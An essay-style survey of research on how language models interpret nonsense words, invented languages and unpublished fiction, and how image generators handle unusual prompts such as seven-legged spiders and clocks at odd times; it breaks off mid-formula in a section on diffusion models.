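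A chatbot that explains "Jabberwocky" may be repeating its training data instead of interpreting unfamiliar words as Alice did, because Carroll's book explains some of the words and Wikipedia repeats the explanations. *The Gostak*, a text-based computer game from 2001, is a better test. Its name comes from "The gostak distims the doshes", a sentence published in 1903 by the schoolmaster Andrew Ingraham. A reader who knows none of these words can still tell that doshes are things one can count and that a gostak can distim them. The whole game is written in this kind of vocabulary, and players must use it in their commands. When the game rejects a command, it shows the message "That's not a dape I recognise", so a dape must be something like a command.

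Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas had a language model play the game. It first typed "Inspect glauds" and "Look glauds", which the game rejected. Then it tried "Vorl glauds", and the game prompted the model to choose one of five glauds. After ten minutes of play, the model correctly defined "dape" as a valid command. Other definitions were vague. For example, it defined "frike" as an action involving gitches, which adds little to the phrase "gitches frike" in the game's opening line.

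Models without web access seem to have learned the meanings of words in the game's language from the game, since they could not translate the words at all until they had played. A model with web access can find dictionaries of the language that players have compiled.

The researchers also turned ordinary texts into nonsense by replacing most nouns, verbs and other content words with random pronounceable strings that don't resemble English words. They kept the word order, endings such as "-ed" and "-ing", and grammatical words such as "the", "with" and "but". In their examples, a word repeated within a text gets the same replacement each time.

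### A football report in nonsense words

One of the texts was a report by the sports network ESPN on a trade by the Pittsburgh Steelers, an American football team. The researchers gave the nonsense version to Gemini 2.5 Pro on the day the report appeared, too soon for the report to be in the training data.

| Original | Nonsense version | Gemini's translation |
|---|---|---|
| "recorded 88 receptions for 884 yards" | "dwoiseed 88 plonges for 884 spelchs" | "had 88 receptions for 884 yards" |
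| "a one-year extension for $12 million" | "a stauce-weash thilm for $12 proose" | "a one-year deal for $12 million" |
| "with the Dolphins" | "with the Phlal" | "with the Eagles" |
| "at his absolute peak" | "at his meethe skounge" | "at his next game" |
| "underpaid on his old contract" | "phrisped on his scybe thwique" | "put on waivers" |
| "relative mediocrity" | "plulk scrowth" | "steady growth" |

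The numbers probably revealed that the subject was football. A player might well catch 88 passes for 884 yards in a season, and few other subjects pair such numbers with the word "for". In that context, "$12 proose" was likely to be a salary in millions. Repetition also helped. "Weash", the nonsense word for "year", occurs three times, once with a plural ending and once in a hyphenated description of a contract, so it had to be a unit of time or something similar.

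Where Gemini lacked these clues, it filled in what football reports usually contain. It left the player's name blank but named the Giants and the Eagles, two real teams that the report doesn't mention. It also lost the writer's argument that the Steelers were buying a player at his peak after seven unimpressive years. Gemini translated those years as a period of steady growth.

The report was new, but the player's figures came from the previous season, so they could have been in Gemini's training data. Gemini got his team wrong and didn't name him, which suggests it was working from the general pattern.

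OpenAI's o3 made larger errors with a recent Reddit post. The writer had bought *ontbijtspek*, a Dutch bacon, and wanted to know whether people in the Netherlands eat it raw. In o3's translation, someone asks whether the flavouring MSG is safe to eat in the United States. The model recovered few of the details, but it did recover the situation, in which a shopper tastes something, reads the label and starts to worry. When the researchers restored only the word "Netherlands", o3 produced a post about Dutch smoked beef that was otherwise very close to the original.

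The surrounding text can help a reader interpret a nonsense sentence even when that text is also nonsense. "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" could mean almost anything on its own. Earlier in the passage, though, a woman "ghunged up a staught zawk, and thwuiffed down", and the man's zawk ends up next to hers. She probably pulled up a chair and sat down, so a zawk is probably a chair. A model translated the man's sentence as "He dragged a spare chair", and the original, from an unpublished text, was "He dragged a second chair".

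Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas present their translations as illustrations and promise a full account of the results. They also plot scores for 150 passages from fiction, podcasts and scripts, using a program that rates how similar two texts are in meaning. They call this a rough measure, and it probably is, because a translation with the right subject could score well even if it changed a statement about mediocrity into one about growth.

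New phrases made of real words seem to be easier. *Dancing with Deer* (2025) tested models on ten invented idioms, such as "dance with the deer" for having a deep conversation. The prompt supplied the meanings, and the models then had to interpret the idioms in new grammatical forms. They succeeded with all ten, though the paper intends this only as a rough guide to what models can do.

### Invented languages

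A nonsense version of an English text is still based on English. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) instead described invented languages to models, without examples, and asked the models to write in them. The title refers to the view that language models only recombine wording they have seen. The researchers tested GPT-4o, OLMo, a Llama model without post-training, and a Qwen model with its reasoning switched on and off, running each 50 times on every task.

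One set of tasks used pairs of letters that are rare in English. A model might produce such pairs just because they appear in the prompt, so the researchers included a control in which the prompt listed the pairs but asked for an ordinary English story. In GPT-4o's typical story, the rare pairs made up 0.2% of all letter pairs in the control and 57% when the prompt described them as the building blocks of a new language. Llama was the only model with no reliable difference between the two conditions.

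Translation between two invented languages was harder. In one task, the first language marks the past with "-qw", the present with "-jx" and the future with "-kz". The second uses "-jx" for the past, "-kz" for the present and "-qw" for the future. A model that copies "-qw" from one language to the other therefore turns the past into the future. The task had about 15 such rules. Another task had about 17 and used mostly digits and punctuation marks, so the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt.

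Most models did much worse on the second task. On a score combining exact and near matches, GPT-4o dropped from 0.29 to 0.14, and Qwen without reasoning dropped from 0.32 to 0.18. With reasoning, Qwen dropped only from 0.38 to 0.37, and it sometimes matched the answer key exactly. The second task also had more rules, so unfamiliar symbols may not account for the whole drop. But Qwen's results suggest that writing out intermediate steps can make up for much of the unfamiliarity.

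### Randomly chosen languages

In these experiments, the models could at least read the rules in English. In *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025) made models work out the rules from examples alone. They generated simple formal languages at random, so a language's chance of appearing did not depend on whether people had written about it.

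Each language consists of strings of the letters a, b and c. A machine with three internal states determines which strings belong. It reads one letter at a time, and its next state depends on its current state and the letter. The state after each letter shows whether the string so far belongs to the language.

In one task, a 1 or a 0 after each letter shows whether the string up to that point belongs, and the model has to supply the last digit. If the language contains the strings with an even number of a's, a short example would be

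a0 b0 a1 c1 a0 b0 a?

The answer is 1, because the last letter is the fourth a. A program can also get this right without using the rule, because the sequence ends in "b0a" and a 1 follows the only other "b0a". Programs that predict from what followed the last few symbols earlier in the sequence use what researchers call n-gram counts. A 4-gram program uses the last three symbols to predict a fourth.

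In the other task, the model saw 30 strings from a language and had to complete a new one so that it belonged too.

| Method | Last digit correct | Valid completion |
|---|---|---|
| Checking every possible three-state machine | 96.4% | 100.0% |
| 6-gram counts | 93.5% | 91.7% |
| 4-gram counts | 91.1% | 89.6% |
| Best language model without a hint | 88.7% (Qwen 2.5 7B) | 82.8% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
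| GPT-5 without a hint | 83.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5 with the more helpful of two hints | 96.7% | 87.5% |

The hints described the hidden machine, either directly or as a house with portals between its rooms. With a hint, GPT-5 did as well on the first task as the program that checked every machine. Even that program misses some answers, because the examples don't always determine which machine is right. GPT-5's main difficulty on this task was evidently recognising what kind of problem it faced. On the second task, it did slightly worse than the 4-gram program even with a hint.

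Gupta and colleagues conclude that language models have learned particular languages but no general theory of language. GPT-5's success with a hint makes this conclusion seem too strong, at least for reasoning models. The experiment is also more than a year old, and it tested GPT-5 on only 30 languages.

### Why English helps

Bayes' rule helps to explain why models could translate a football report made of nonsense but did badly on much simpler languages. A model that translates nonsense into English is in effect looking for a likely original:

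P(original | nonsense) is proportional to P(nonsense | original) × P(original)

The first factor on the right rules out any text that doesn't fit the remaining words, endings and numbers. Many texts still fit, and P(original), the probability of each as a piece of English, determines which of them is most likely. A language model estimates that probability very well because it was pretrained to do so.

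For the random languages, this knowledge is of almost no use and can mislead the model. No rule is much more typical than another, so the model has only the examples to go on. In one of the languages, the letters stand for 0, 1 and 2, and a string belongs if its total is divisible by 3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never identified this rule in 1,000 attempts. In a sample of 60 of its explanations, it proposed patterns that repeat every two steps more often than patterns that repeat every three, although the prompt specified three rooms. The n-gram programs did better because they relied only on counts from the examples.

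The knowledge that makes nonsense readable also explains Gemini's mistakes. "Steady growth" is a likely phrase in a report about an athlete, and nothing in the nonsense ruled it out. Literature can cause a similar problem even when every word is familiar, because a writer may say something that stories don't usually say.

### Unpublished stories

*Reading Subtext* (Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested three models on summarizing fiction they could not have seen. Nine writers, eight of whom had a degree in writing, supplied 25 unpublished stories and judged the models' summaries of their own stories. To check that the stories were unfamiliar, the researchers calculated their perplexity for Llama 2 7B, a small model. It ranged from 9.2 to 21.6, compared with 1.3 for the first chapter of *Pride and Prejudice*, which the model had seen in training.

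The writers rated each summary from 1 to 4 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and analysis. The models date from 2023.

| Model | Average rating | Top rating for accuracy | Top rating for analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.38 | 44% | 56% |
| Claude 2.1 | 3.12 | 30% | 43% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.54 | 8% | 20% |

Llama 2 was at a disadvantage because it could read the longer stories only in pieces and sometimes merged two characters or split one in two.

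Some summaries impressed the writers, one of whom found analysis in a summary "that even I—the writer—hadn't done". The most common faults included vagueness and interpretations the story didn't support. Models also missed what stories implied. In one story, the sentence "The cold settled into me" means that the narrator dies on a mountain, but a summary reported that the narrator decided to stay at the summit. Claude 2.1 missed another narrator's attraction to a character, Arkady, despite hints such as "He looked nice" and "I felt warm in the cheeks", and gave the scene a more conventional romantic reading.

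All three models did worse on stories with an unreliable narrator, whose account the reader is not supposed to trust. One such narrator wants a "small, normal life" and thinks a woman he meets is just like him, but he also says she loves travelling. GPT-4 reported that the two shared a desire for a simple life, although the only evidence is the narrator's word and her love of travelling suggests otherwise. The differences in rating were modest (3.28 versus 3.45 for GPT-4) and are based on ten stories with unreliable narrators and 15 without.

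The stories' perplexity had no clear relationship with the ratings, so unusual wording probably didn't cause the errors. The study included no summaries of published stories for comparison, and none by human readers, so it can't show how much of the difficulty came from the stories being new.

Young (2026), in *Can AI Understand Literature?*, quotes Subbiah's remark that even the best model is "essentially a coin flip" as a literary analyst. The remark roughly matches GPT-4's share of top ratings, but GPT-4 is a model from 2023, and a summary that missed the top rating could still be good.

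### New poems and reversed metaphors

GPT-4 had done better with poetry a year earlier. In *Large Language Model Displays Emergent Ability to Interpret Novel Literary Metaphors*, Ichien, Stamenković and Holyoak (2023) gave it eight short poems, six of them unpublished and the other two published too recently to be in its training data. The poet and editor Koon Woon graded its interpretations without knowing that a program had written them. He rated seven excellent and one good. He had written three of the poems himself, so he knew what he had meant by them.

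After grading all eight interpretations, Woon complained that the critic he was reading relied on a formula "and perhaps is an AI program". He thought the interpretations were accurate about themes but weak on how a poem feels to a reader, and compared them to a good-looking meal without much taste. This is one reader's opinion, but he noticed a problem that his grades didn't measure, which is that each interpretation could be right about its poem and still be too similar to the others.

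The same study includes a more exact test of unusual expressions. The researchers translated 55 metaphors from Serbian poetry into English and reversed them, so that "A man is a butterfly" became "A butterfly is a man". They counted how often an interpretation restored the original order by describing the man instead of the butterfly. GPT-4 did this for 56% of the reversed metaphors, and students did it in 50% of their answers. GPT-4 also tended to restore the same metaphors as the students.

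GPT-4 read "Radiance is love" as the more usual "Love is radiance" and wrote about love's power to illuminate. But it read "A sad theatre is a cemetery" as written, describing a theatre that had lost its purpose and become lifeless. Restoring the usual order is reasonable when a sentence looks like a mistake, but in a poem the reversal may be deliberate, and a reader who undoes it would then miss the point.

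### Remembering a novel and reading it

Two studies from 2026 tested newer models, but on published novels and plays. A model given a famous book in its prompt can draw on both the text and what it remembers of the book, and the two are hard to separate. In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 25 classics, first from memory and then from the full text. The full-text prompt left out the title and told the model not to use anything it already knew about the book.

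For each book, the researchers compared each of five summaries written from the full text with each of five written from memory, making 25 pairs. The same two models acted as judges. A book's score could range from −25, if the summary from the full text won every comparison, to 25, if the one from memory always won. Most books had negative scores, many below −20, so the summaries written from the full text usually won.

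The exceptions included *Hamlet* and *The Divine Comedy*, which scored between 19 and 25 with Gemini as the writer. *The Count of Monte Cristo* scored above 20 with some combinations of writer and judge, and *Ulysses* usually scored above zero. The researchers suggest that models struggle with the unconventional structure of *Ulysses* and the length of *Monte Cristo*, and that remembering a book avoids both problems.

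These results need some caution because the judges had to choose the more complete summary without having the books, so an invented event could have counted in a summary's favour. Model judges can also be far too generous. When Subbiah and colleagues had Claude 2.1 rate the summaries of unpublished stories, it gave 85% of them the top rating for accuracy, while the writers gave that rating to 27%. Fu and colleagues checked some of the exceptional summaries by hand and mostly agreed with the judges. They also found that some of Gemini's summaries of *The Divine Comedy* from the full text were unfinished, so the summary from memory could win without being especially good.

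*Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) compared Wikipedia's human-written plot summaries of 150 novels with nine models' summaries of the same books. The models sometimes had the full text and sometimes only the title and author. Another model then matched each summary sentence to the chapters it described, scoring about 80 out of 100 against human annotators' work.

When the models were given only a title, 23% of the sentences in their summaries matched no chapter, and the summaries skipped 42% of the chapters. With the full text, these figures fell to 5% and 27%. An unmatched sentence may be accurate background, such as the year a novel is set, but smaller models in particular invented more without the text. This is better evidence for the value of reading than a judge's opinion about completeness, because the matching relied on the chapters themselves.

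Having the full text made the models more accurate but less like human readers in what they emphasised. On a scale from 0 for the beginning of a novel to 1 for the end, the average position of the events in a summary was 0.54 for Wikipedia, 0.53 for models with only the title, and 0.57 for models with the full text. The bias was more noticeable in the final chapters, where coverage spiked in summaries by most of the models, including GPT-5.4.

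This may be partly because models have trouble finding the right passage in a long text. Hicke and colleagues looked inside Qwen 3.5 9B to see which chapter it drew on most while writing each sentence. That chapter was one that the sentence described in at least 86% of cases for *Carmilla*, which has 17 chapters, but in at most 33% for *Rookwood*, which has 51.

All of these books are old and well known, so the results don't show how a 2026 model would handle a long, experimental novel that nobody has discussed, where it couldn't rely on memory.

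### When a fluent interpretation flattens a work

An interpretation flattens a work if it replaces something unusual in the text with what such texts normally contain. Gemini did this when it described the footballer's mediocre years as steady growth, as did GPT-4 when it believed an unreliable narrator. This is a kind of familiar-form substitution, but it is harder to detect than a wrong answer to an altered riddle because the interpretation may be fluent and mostly correct, and there is rarely an answer key.

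A critic who wants to show that a model has flattened a work has to find the feature that makes the work unusual and show that the interpretation would be the same without it. Showing that the model left things out is not enough, because every summary does that. Showing that it disagreed with the author isn't enough either. The writer who found unexpected analysis in a summary of their own story was pleased with it.

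One way to do this is to write a second version of the work that changes only that feature. For the story about the mountain, the critic could add a final line in which the narrator gets up and starts the descent. The critic would then give each version to the model in a separate conversation and ask what happens at the end. The critic should not ask whether the narrator dies, because that question would suggest that something is hidden.

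| Answer for the original | Answer for the altered version | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator dies | The narrator starts down | The model understood the implied death |
| The narrator stays at the summit | The narrator starts down | It followed the stated events but missed the implication |
| The narrator dies | The narrator dies | It expects stories like this to end in death |

The critic would need to repeat the question several times and use more than one story, because a single answer could be luck. Giving both versions to human readers would also help. If most of them miss the death too, the clue may be too faint, and the model has read the story no more superficially than they have. People also read the unusual as the usual, as the students did when they restored the reversed metaphors about as often as GPT-4.

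Woon's complaint about a formula concerns many interpretations at once, so it needs another kind of test. A critic could collect a model's interpretations of ten new poems, remove the titles, names and quotations, and ask readers who know the poems to match each interpretation to its poem. The critic could then repeat the test with interpretations by human critics. If readers could match the human interpretations but did little better than chance with the model's, the model's would be accurate only as descriptions of what poems are generally about.

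## Image generators given unusual or impossible prompts

An image generator can leave out the unusual details of a prompt and produce the image that similar prompts usually lead to, much as a language model can respond to an unusual story as if it were a typical one. The image generator's mistakes are often easier to check than a misreading of a novel, because anyone can count a spider's legs or read the time on a clock.

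### From noise to a picture

Most image generators of the past few years are diffusion models. To train one, a developer mixes random noise into a captioned picture and has a network estimate the noise. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models*, give the mixture at step t as

z_t = √ᾱ_t × z₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) × ε

Here z₀ is the original picture, usually in a compressed form, and ε is the noise. The number ᾱ_t falls from 1 towards 0 as t increases. When ᾱ_t is 0.64, for example, the mixture is 0.8 times the picture plus 0.6 times the noise.

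The program makes a new picture by running this process backwards from pure noise, often in about 50 steps. At each step, the network estimates the noise, guided by the encoded prompt, and the program removes part of it.

That influence is often too weak by itself, so most systems amplify it with a technique called guidance. Developers leave out the caption for some training examples, which teaches the same network to estimate noise without a prompt. At each step, the program then makes both estimates and combines them:

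guided estimate = ω × (estimate with the prompt) + (1 − ω) × (estimate without it)

The number ω is the guidance scale. Suppose the estimate for one point in the picture is 0.3 with the prompt and 0.2 without it. With ω = 7, the guided estimate is 7 × 0.3 − 6 × 0.2 = 0.9. The prompt raised the estimate by 0.1, and guidance multiplied that increase by seven.

Some newer systems predict a picture token by token instead. According to a passage that Willison quotes, they include OpenAI's gpt-image-1 and Google's Nano Banana, which uses 1,290 tokens per picture. Toback, in *A New Top Banana*, reports that GPT Image 2, which OpenAI released in April 2026, uses a language model to break the prompt into parts and plan the layout before drawing begins. The details are uncertain because Toback's article is an informal blog post that relies largely on secondary sources. Such planning could plausibly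 help with odd prompts. For example, a language model can work out that a spider with one leg missing has seven legs, and include that number in the plan for the drawing.

### How the usual picture overrides the words

Bayes' rule applies to pictures as well as to text. Guidance roughly raises one of its two factors, how well the prompt fits a picture, to the power ω:

score of a picture = P(prompt | picture)^ω × P(picture)

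Suppose, with invented numbers, that pictures of eight-legged spiders are 10,000 times as common as pictures of seven-legged ones, and that a model rates the prompt "a seven-legged spider" as fitting a seven-legged picture three times better. Without guidance (ω = 1), the eight-legged picture is about 3,300 times as likely as the seven-legged one. With ω = 7, the factor of three becomes 3⁷, or 2,187, and the eight-legged picture is about 4.6 times as likely. With ω = 9, the seven-legged picture is about twice as likely as the eight-legged one.

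Very strong guidance tends to make pictures garish and alike. Stronger guidance also doesn't help if the model scores two pictures as fitting the prompt equally well. Few captions mention how many legs a spider has, so a model may have learned to treat "seven-legged spider" as another way of asking for a spider. Pictures of seven-legged and eight-legged spiders would then score the same, so the ratio of their scores would be 1, and raising it to a higher power would not change it.

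*Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts* (Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues, 2025) used attention maps to show how strongly each word in a prompt influences each area of a picture. In a picture of a howling wolf, "howling" influenced both the wolf's mouth and the moon, which the prompt hadn't mentioned. "Dragon" similarly influenced flames. When the prompt was for a woman writing with a dart, "writing" and "dart" both influenced the area around her hand, but "writing" had the stronger influence, and the model failed to replace the pen with a dart.

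Jiang and colleagues call this tendency "common knowledge bias". Their examples include a yawning orange and a shrimp made of steel, which models drew much like an ordinary orange and an ordinary shrimp. They also found that the influence of the unusual word could fade in the later steps. To counter this, they have the model estimate the noise for "a hairy octopus" and for "an octopus", then subtract the second estimate from the first. The difference is roughly the effect of "hairy", and they add it to the guided estimate with extra weight. Because this can distort the animal, they also give the model the outline of an ordinary octopus during some of the steps.

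### Four kinds of difficult prompt

Prompts can be hard to draw for different reasons, and for some of them no correct picture exists.

| Kind of prompt | Example | Can a picture satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rare but possible | A spider with seven legs | Yes |
| Contrary to photographers' habits | A wine glass full to the brim, or a clock at 2:35 | Yes, and anyone could photograph it |
| Contradictory | A girl who is smiling and frowning at once | No, unless it shows two moments or two faces |
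| Geometrically impossible | A square circle | No, though a trick of perspective may come close |

An image generator learns how often something appears in pictures, which can differ greatly from how often it occurs in life. Clocks show 2:35 as often as 10:10, but photographs of clocks favour 10:10. Seven-legged spiders, by contrast, are uncommon both in life and in pictures.

Huberman and colleagues distinguish direct contradictions, such as the smiling and frowning girl, from contextual contradictions. They say A contextually contradicts B if the model associates A with C, and C contradicts B. Their example is crying at Disneyland, which is possible, but the model associates Disneyland with happiness. Whether a prompt is contextually contradictory therefore depends on the model, and many rare prompts qualify.

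Pictures of an impossible object can be common. Artists have drawn staircases that climb forever in a loop, and others have copied the drawings many times, so such a staircase may be easier for a generator to draw than a spider with seven legs.

### Extra ears and missing legs

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, has tried the same strange prompts on successive image generators. *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (Davis, 2025) compares results for 17 prompts first run on OpenAI's DALL-E 2 in September and October 2022. DALL-E 2 drew even a glass-topped table on wooden legs correctly in only two of four pictures.

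In November 2024 and July 2025, Davis gave the prompts to ChatGPT, allowing three attempts at each and describing what was wrong after each failure. ChatGPT failed on 11 of the 17 prompts in 2024 and on four in 2025. In 2025 it drew a rabbit with four ears and a violin without a bridge, after failing three times on each in 2024. It needed two attempts to draw a rabbit with human ears, because the ears in the first image were roughly human in shape but as long as a rabbit's.

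The remaining failures mostly involved removing or replacing a part. When asked for an aeroplane with eagle's wings, ChatGPT kept the metal wings as well. When Davis asked for only the eagle's wings, it replaced the tail stabilisers too. It eventually drew a bicycle without wheels, but the chain never formed a proper loop. Davis also added a prompt for a bicycle with both pedals visible, and ChatGPT failed all three attempts. This is one person's judgement of a small set of pictures, but the same person used the same prompts each time, so the improvement over eight months is probably real.

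In a later test, *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can't Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want*, Keleher describes asking each new generator for the silhouette of a spider without its left front leg. Gemini drew all eight legs. ChatGPT Images 2.0, the 2026 product built on GPT Image 2, left out the wrong leg. After further requests, it drew a spider with five legs and a fragment of the unwanted one floating beside it. Someone with more experience of these generators then got the right picture after a few attempts. The model could evidently draw it, but not reliably from a plain request.

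Image generators have trouble drawing an animal with a requested, unusual number of legs, even though they sometimes draw the wrong number by accident. A model can add an extra leg just by losing track of the count, but to meet the request it has to keep track and stop at the right number.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide larger numbers in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, although they were studying how models read pictures. To get pictures that break expectations, they had Google's Gemini edit ordinary ones, for example by turning a stop sign into a diamond or giving an animal a set number of legs. Two people who didn't know what each picture was meant to show then answered a question about it, and the researchers kept the picture only if both gave the intended answer and found its quality acceptable.

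| What Gemini had to change | Pictures made | Pictures accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of a traffic sign | 133 | 90.2% |
| Colour of an animal | 135 | 88.9% |
| Direction an object faces | 158 | 50.6% |
| Position of one object relative to another | 208 | 38.5% |
| Number of an animal's legs | 302 | 36.4% |
| All tasks | 936 | 54.5% |

The rejected pictures include blurred and ambiguous ones, so some may have followed the prompt. Legs are also easier to hide or confuse than colours. Even so, a gap of more than 50 points between colour and leg count fits Davis's and Keleher's experience. Adding a third leg to a flamingo means changing its outline, finding a place for the leg on the body and making the stance plausible, none of which is needed to recolour it.

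### Clocks and full wine glasses

Drawing a wine glass filled to the rim became a well-known test because image generators kept drawing the glass partly full. OpenRouter's *All benchmarks* includes the prompt among its image tests and explains that the glass is about a third full in almost every wine photograph. The prompt should otherwise be easy, since it requires no unusual objects or counting.

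One developer trained a version of Stable Diffusion, an open diffusion model, to draw full glasses. A generator can therefore pass this test while its other habits stay the same. A clock is a more informative test because a prompt can ask for hundreds of times other than 10:10, the time watch advertisements have shown for decades. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues, 2026) tested four older diffusion models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux.1. Fewer than 1% of the clocks the models drew had both hands within 6 degrees of the correct position for the requested time. The models had similar trouble drawing a stated fraction of a round object such as a pizza, and often drew all of it or a conventional slice.

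The researchers attribute the errors to specifying angles in words. At 2:35, the hour hand stands at 77.5 degrees from the top and the minute hand at 210, but the prompt contains neither number. They trained a small network to turn each angle's sine and cosine into an artificial word, which they added to the prompt. Sines and cosines reflect the fact that 359 degrees is almost the same angle as 1 degree. With this method, 63% to 78% of the clocks were correct, depending on who or what read the time. For fractions, accuracy rose from roughly 20% to 89.5%, and it was nearly as high for kinds of objects not included in the training.

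In *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) tested newer models in October 2026 by asking for pictures of three identical clocks. When the prompt did not mention a time, 69% of the pictures from 20 models had all three clocks at 10:10. Giving the times in digits (2:35, 6:50 and 11:20) reduced this to 21%, but only 34% of the pictures had all three times right. Describing the position of each hand in words did no better, at 30%. When Cazzaniga also attached a simple drawing of the three dials, 75% were right.

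The average conceals very large differences between models.

| Model | Right with digits | Right with hands described | Right with a drawing added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 2.5 Flare | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| GPT 2.5 Sunburst | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Nano Banana 2.1 | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| MAI Image 2.5 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Flux.3 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 0 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
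| Krea 2 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

Flare and Sunburst are the two versions of GPT Image 2.5, which OpenAI released in September 2026. On a second website that offers many of the same models, both were again right in all 18 pictures with digits, while Google's Nano Banana 2.1 was right in 16 of 18 and Flux.3 in none. The best current models have overcome the clock problem, at least for the three times tested, but others released at about the same time have made no visible progress.

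Cazzaniga counted a clock as right if its minute hand was within five minutes (30 degrees) of the target, so these scores aren't comparable with Güzelant and colleagues' stricter ones. Halving the tolerance cut the share of correct pictures from 34% to 19% with digits, but only from 75% to 69% with the drawing. AI models also read the clocks. Two of them agreed on 96% of the dials without being given the requested times, though they could have made some of the same errors.

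The tendency to draw clocks at 10:10 explains only part of the failure. When the prompt gave the time in digits, 44% of the incorrect clocks showed 10:10. Most of the others had their hands in some other wrong position, and a few had the hour and minute hands swapped. In an earlier trial, one model printed the requested times as digits in small windows on the dials but drew the hands at 10:10.

The drawing may have helped so much because it supplies the angles directly. It also shows a plain dial, which some models copied, and a plainer dial may be easier to draw or read. *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a similar aid now available to users, a tool for sketching a layout that ChatGPT then uses as a guide.

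In its announcement, OpenAI also promises a better understanding of complex visual instructions, but it gives no figures for strange prompts. GPT Image 2.6 has since come out. Meow Apps, a site that compares image models, says 2.6 is much faster than 2.5 and gives similar results, but it comments on speed, price and the accuracy of text in pictures. It doesn't say whether 2.6 is as good at clocks, or whether either version would leave out the correct leg of Keleher's spider.

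### Substitute prompts at different stages

A diffusion model sets the overall layout of a picture in its early steps and adds detail later. Huberman and colleagues found that, as a result, some early mistakes can't be corrected. When they asked for a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday, the first steps produced the dark sky and moon that usually accompany these animals. Later steps could add detail to the night scene but couldn't change it to day.

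One remedy is to change the prompt partway through generation. To produce a wolf and a bat at midday, the program starts with a dog and a bird at midday, which the model is unlikely to place at night. Once the daytime layout is fixed, the program switches to the real prompt, and the dog and bird become a wolf and a bat.

The substitute has to have the right general shape. When the researchers began with a rat instead of a bird, the layout had nothing in the air, and the result was a seated wolf with a bat's wings. Leaving out the difficult object at first also works poorly. A snowman added to a desert scene at step 5 came out small because the desert had already filled the space. Switching too early brings back the contradiction, while switching too late changes only fine details.

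GPT-4o, given 20 worked examples, chose the substitutes and the timing. The prompt for a tent inside a bedroom began with a pillow fort, and the one for a mother duck guarding three rubber ducks began with ducklings. The researchers tested the method on three sets of prompts, two of which they had compiled from especially difficult cases, and found that it followed the prompts considerably better than the image model alone.

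The unchanged image model could draw a wolf at midday once it had the layout. This is good evidence that the error occurred because the model had no way to get from the word "howling" to a sunny scene. The method can't help with a direct contradiction, such as a face that is both smiling and frowning, because there is no layout to start from.

### Pictures of worlds with different laws

Bertrand Russell described a turkey that expects food on the day the farmer comes to kill it, because the farmer has always brought food before. In *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*, Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026) asked whether image generators similarly rely on what usually happens. They wrote 1,092 sets of three prompts based on school-level science and social studies. In each set, one prompt describes an ordinary situation, another changes a law of nature and states the visible result, and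 the third gives only the changed law, so the generator must infer the result.

For example, an ordinary prompt might ask for an apple falling from a tree. A second version could add that gravity pulls to the left and the apple flies sideways, and a third could mention only the leftward gravity. Two AI models graded the pictures from 0 to 1. These scores are from one of them, Qwen3-VL.

| Model | Ordinary | Changed law, result stated | Changed law only |
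|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| BAGEL with written reasoning | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Seedream 5.0 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.59 |

All 14 models did worse when a law changed, and worse still when they had to infer the result. BAGEL nearly doubled its score on the hardest prompts when it wrote out some reasoning before drawing. This is the clearest sign in these tests that planning in words helps, although it comes from one small model.

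Lei and colleagues suggest that a stronger grasp of the ordinary world may make it harder for a model to depict a different one. Their table gives little support for this, since the four commercial models scored best on both ordinary and altered prompts. The drop in scores from ordinary to altered prompts is probably somewhat exaggerated for the weaker models, because the researchers gave an altered picture zero whenever the model's ordinary picture in the same set scored below 0.5.

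They also ran three smaller tests on ten open models to find the source of the difficulty. The results suggest that the models have more trouble with rules than with unfamiliar combinations. With 113 rarely paired concepts, the models scored between 0.80 and 0.90, compared with 0.92 to 0.99 for common pairs. When the task was to apply a stated rule to simple symbols, no model scored above 0.61, even when the rule was a normal one. Four of the ten scored at most 0.02 lower when the rule changed, because they were failing to follow any rule more than they were reverting to the usual one.

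In the remaining test, the researchers replaced the names of things with descriptions, as one might write "a striped animal like a horse" instead of "zebra". If a name leads a model to produce the usual scene, a description should weaken that association. Scores rose for all ten models, but by only 0.01 to 0.09. The usual associations of words are therefore an obstacle here, but a fairly small one.

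Good results on one kind of strange prompt don't guarantee good results on another. Nano Banana Pro scored highest on altered laws, but in Cazzaniga's test, none of its nine pictures with digits had all three clocks right.

### How new pictures are composed from patches

It is not obvious why a diffusion model can draw anything new. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, start from the fact that a model that learned its training task perfectly would only ever reproduce its training pictures. At each step, such a model would change the picture in the direction

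Σ W(x) × (√ᾱ_t × x − current picture) / (1 − ᾱ_t)

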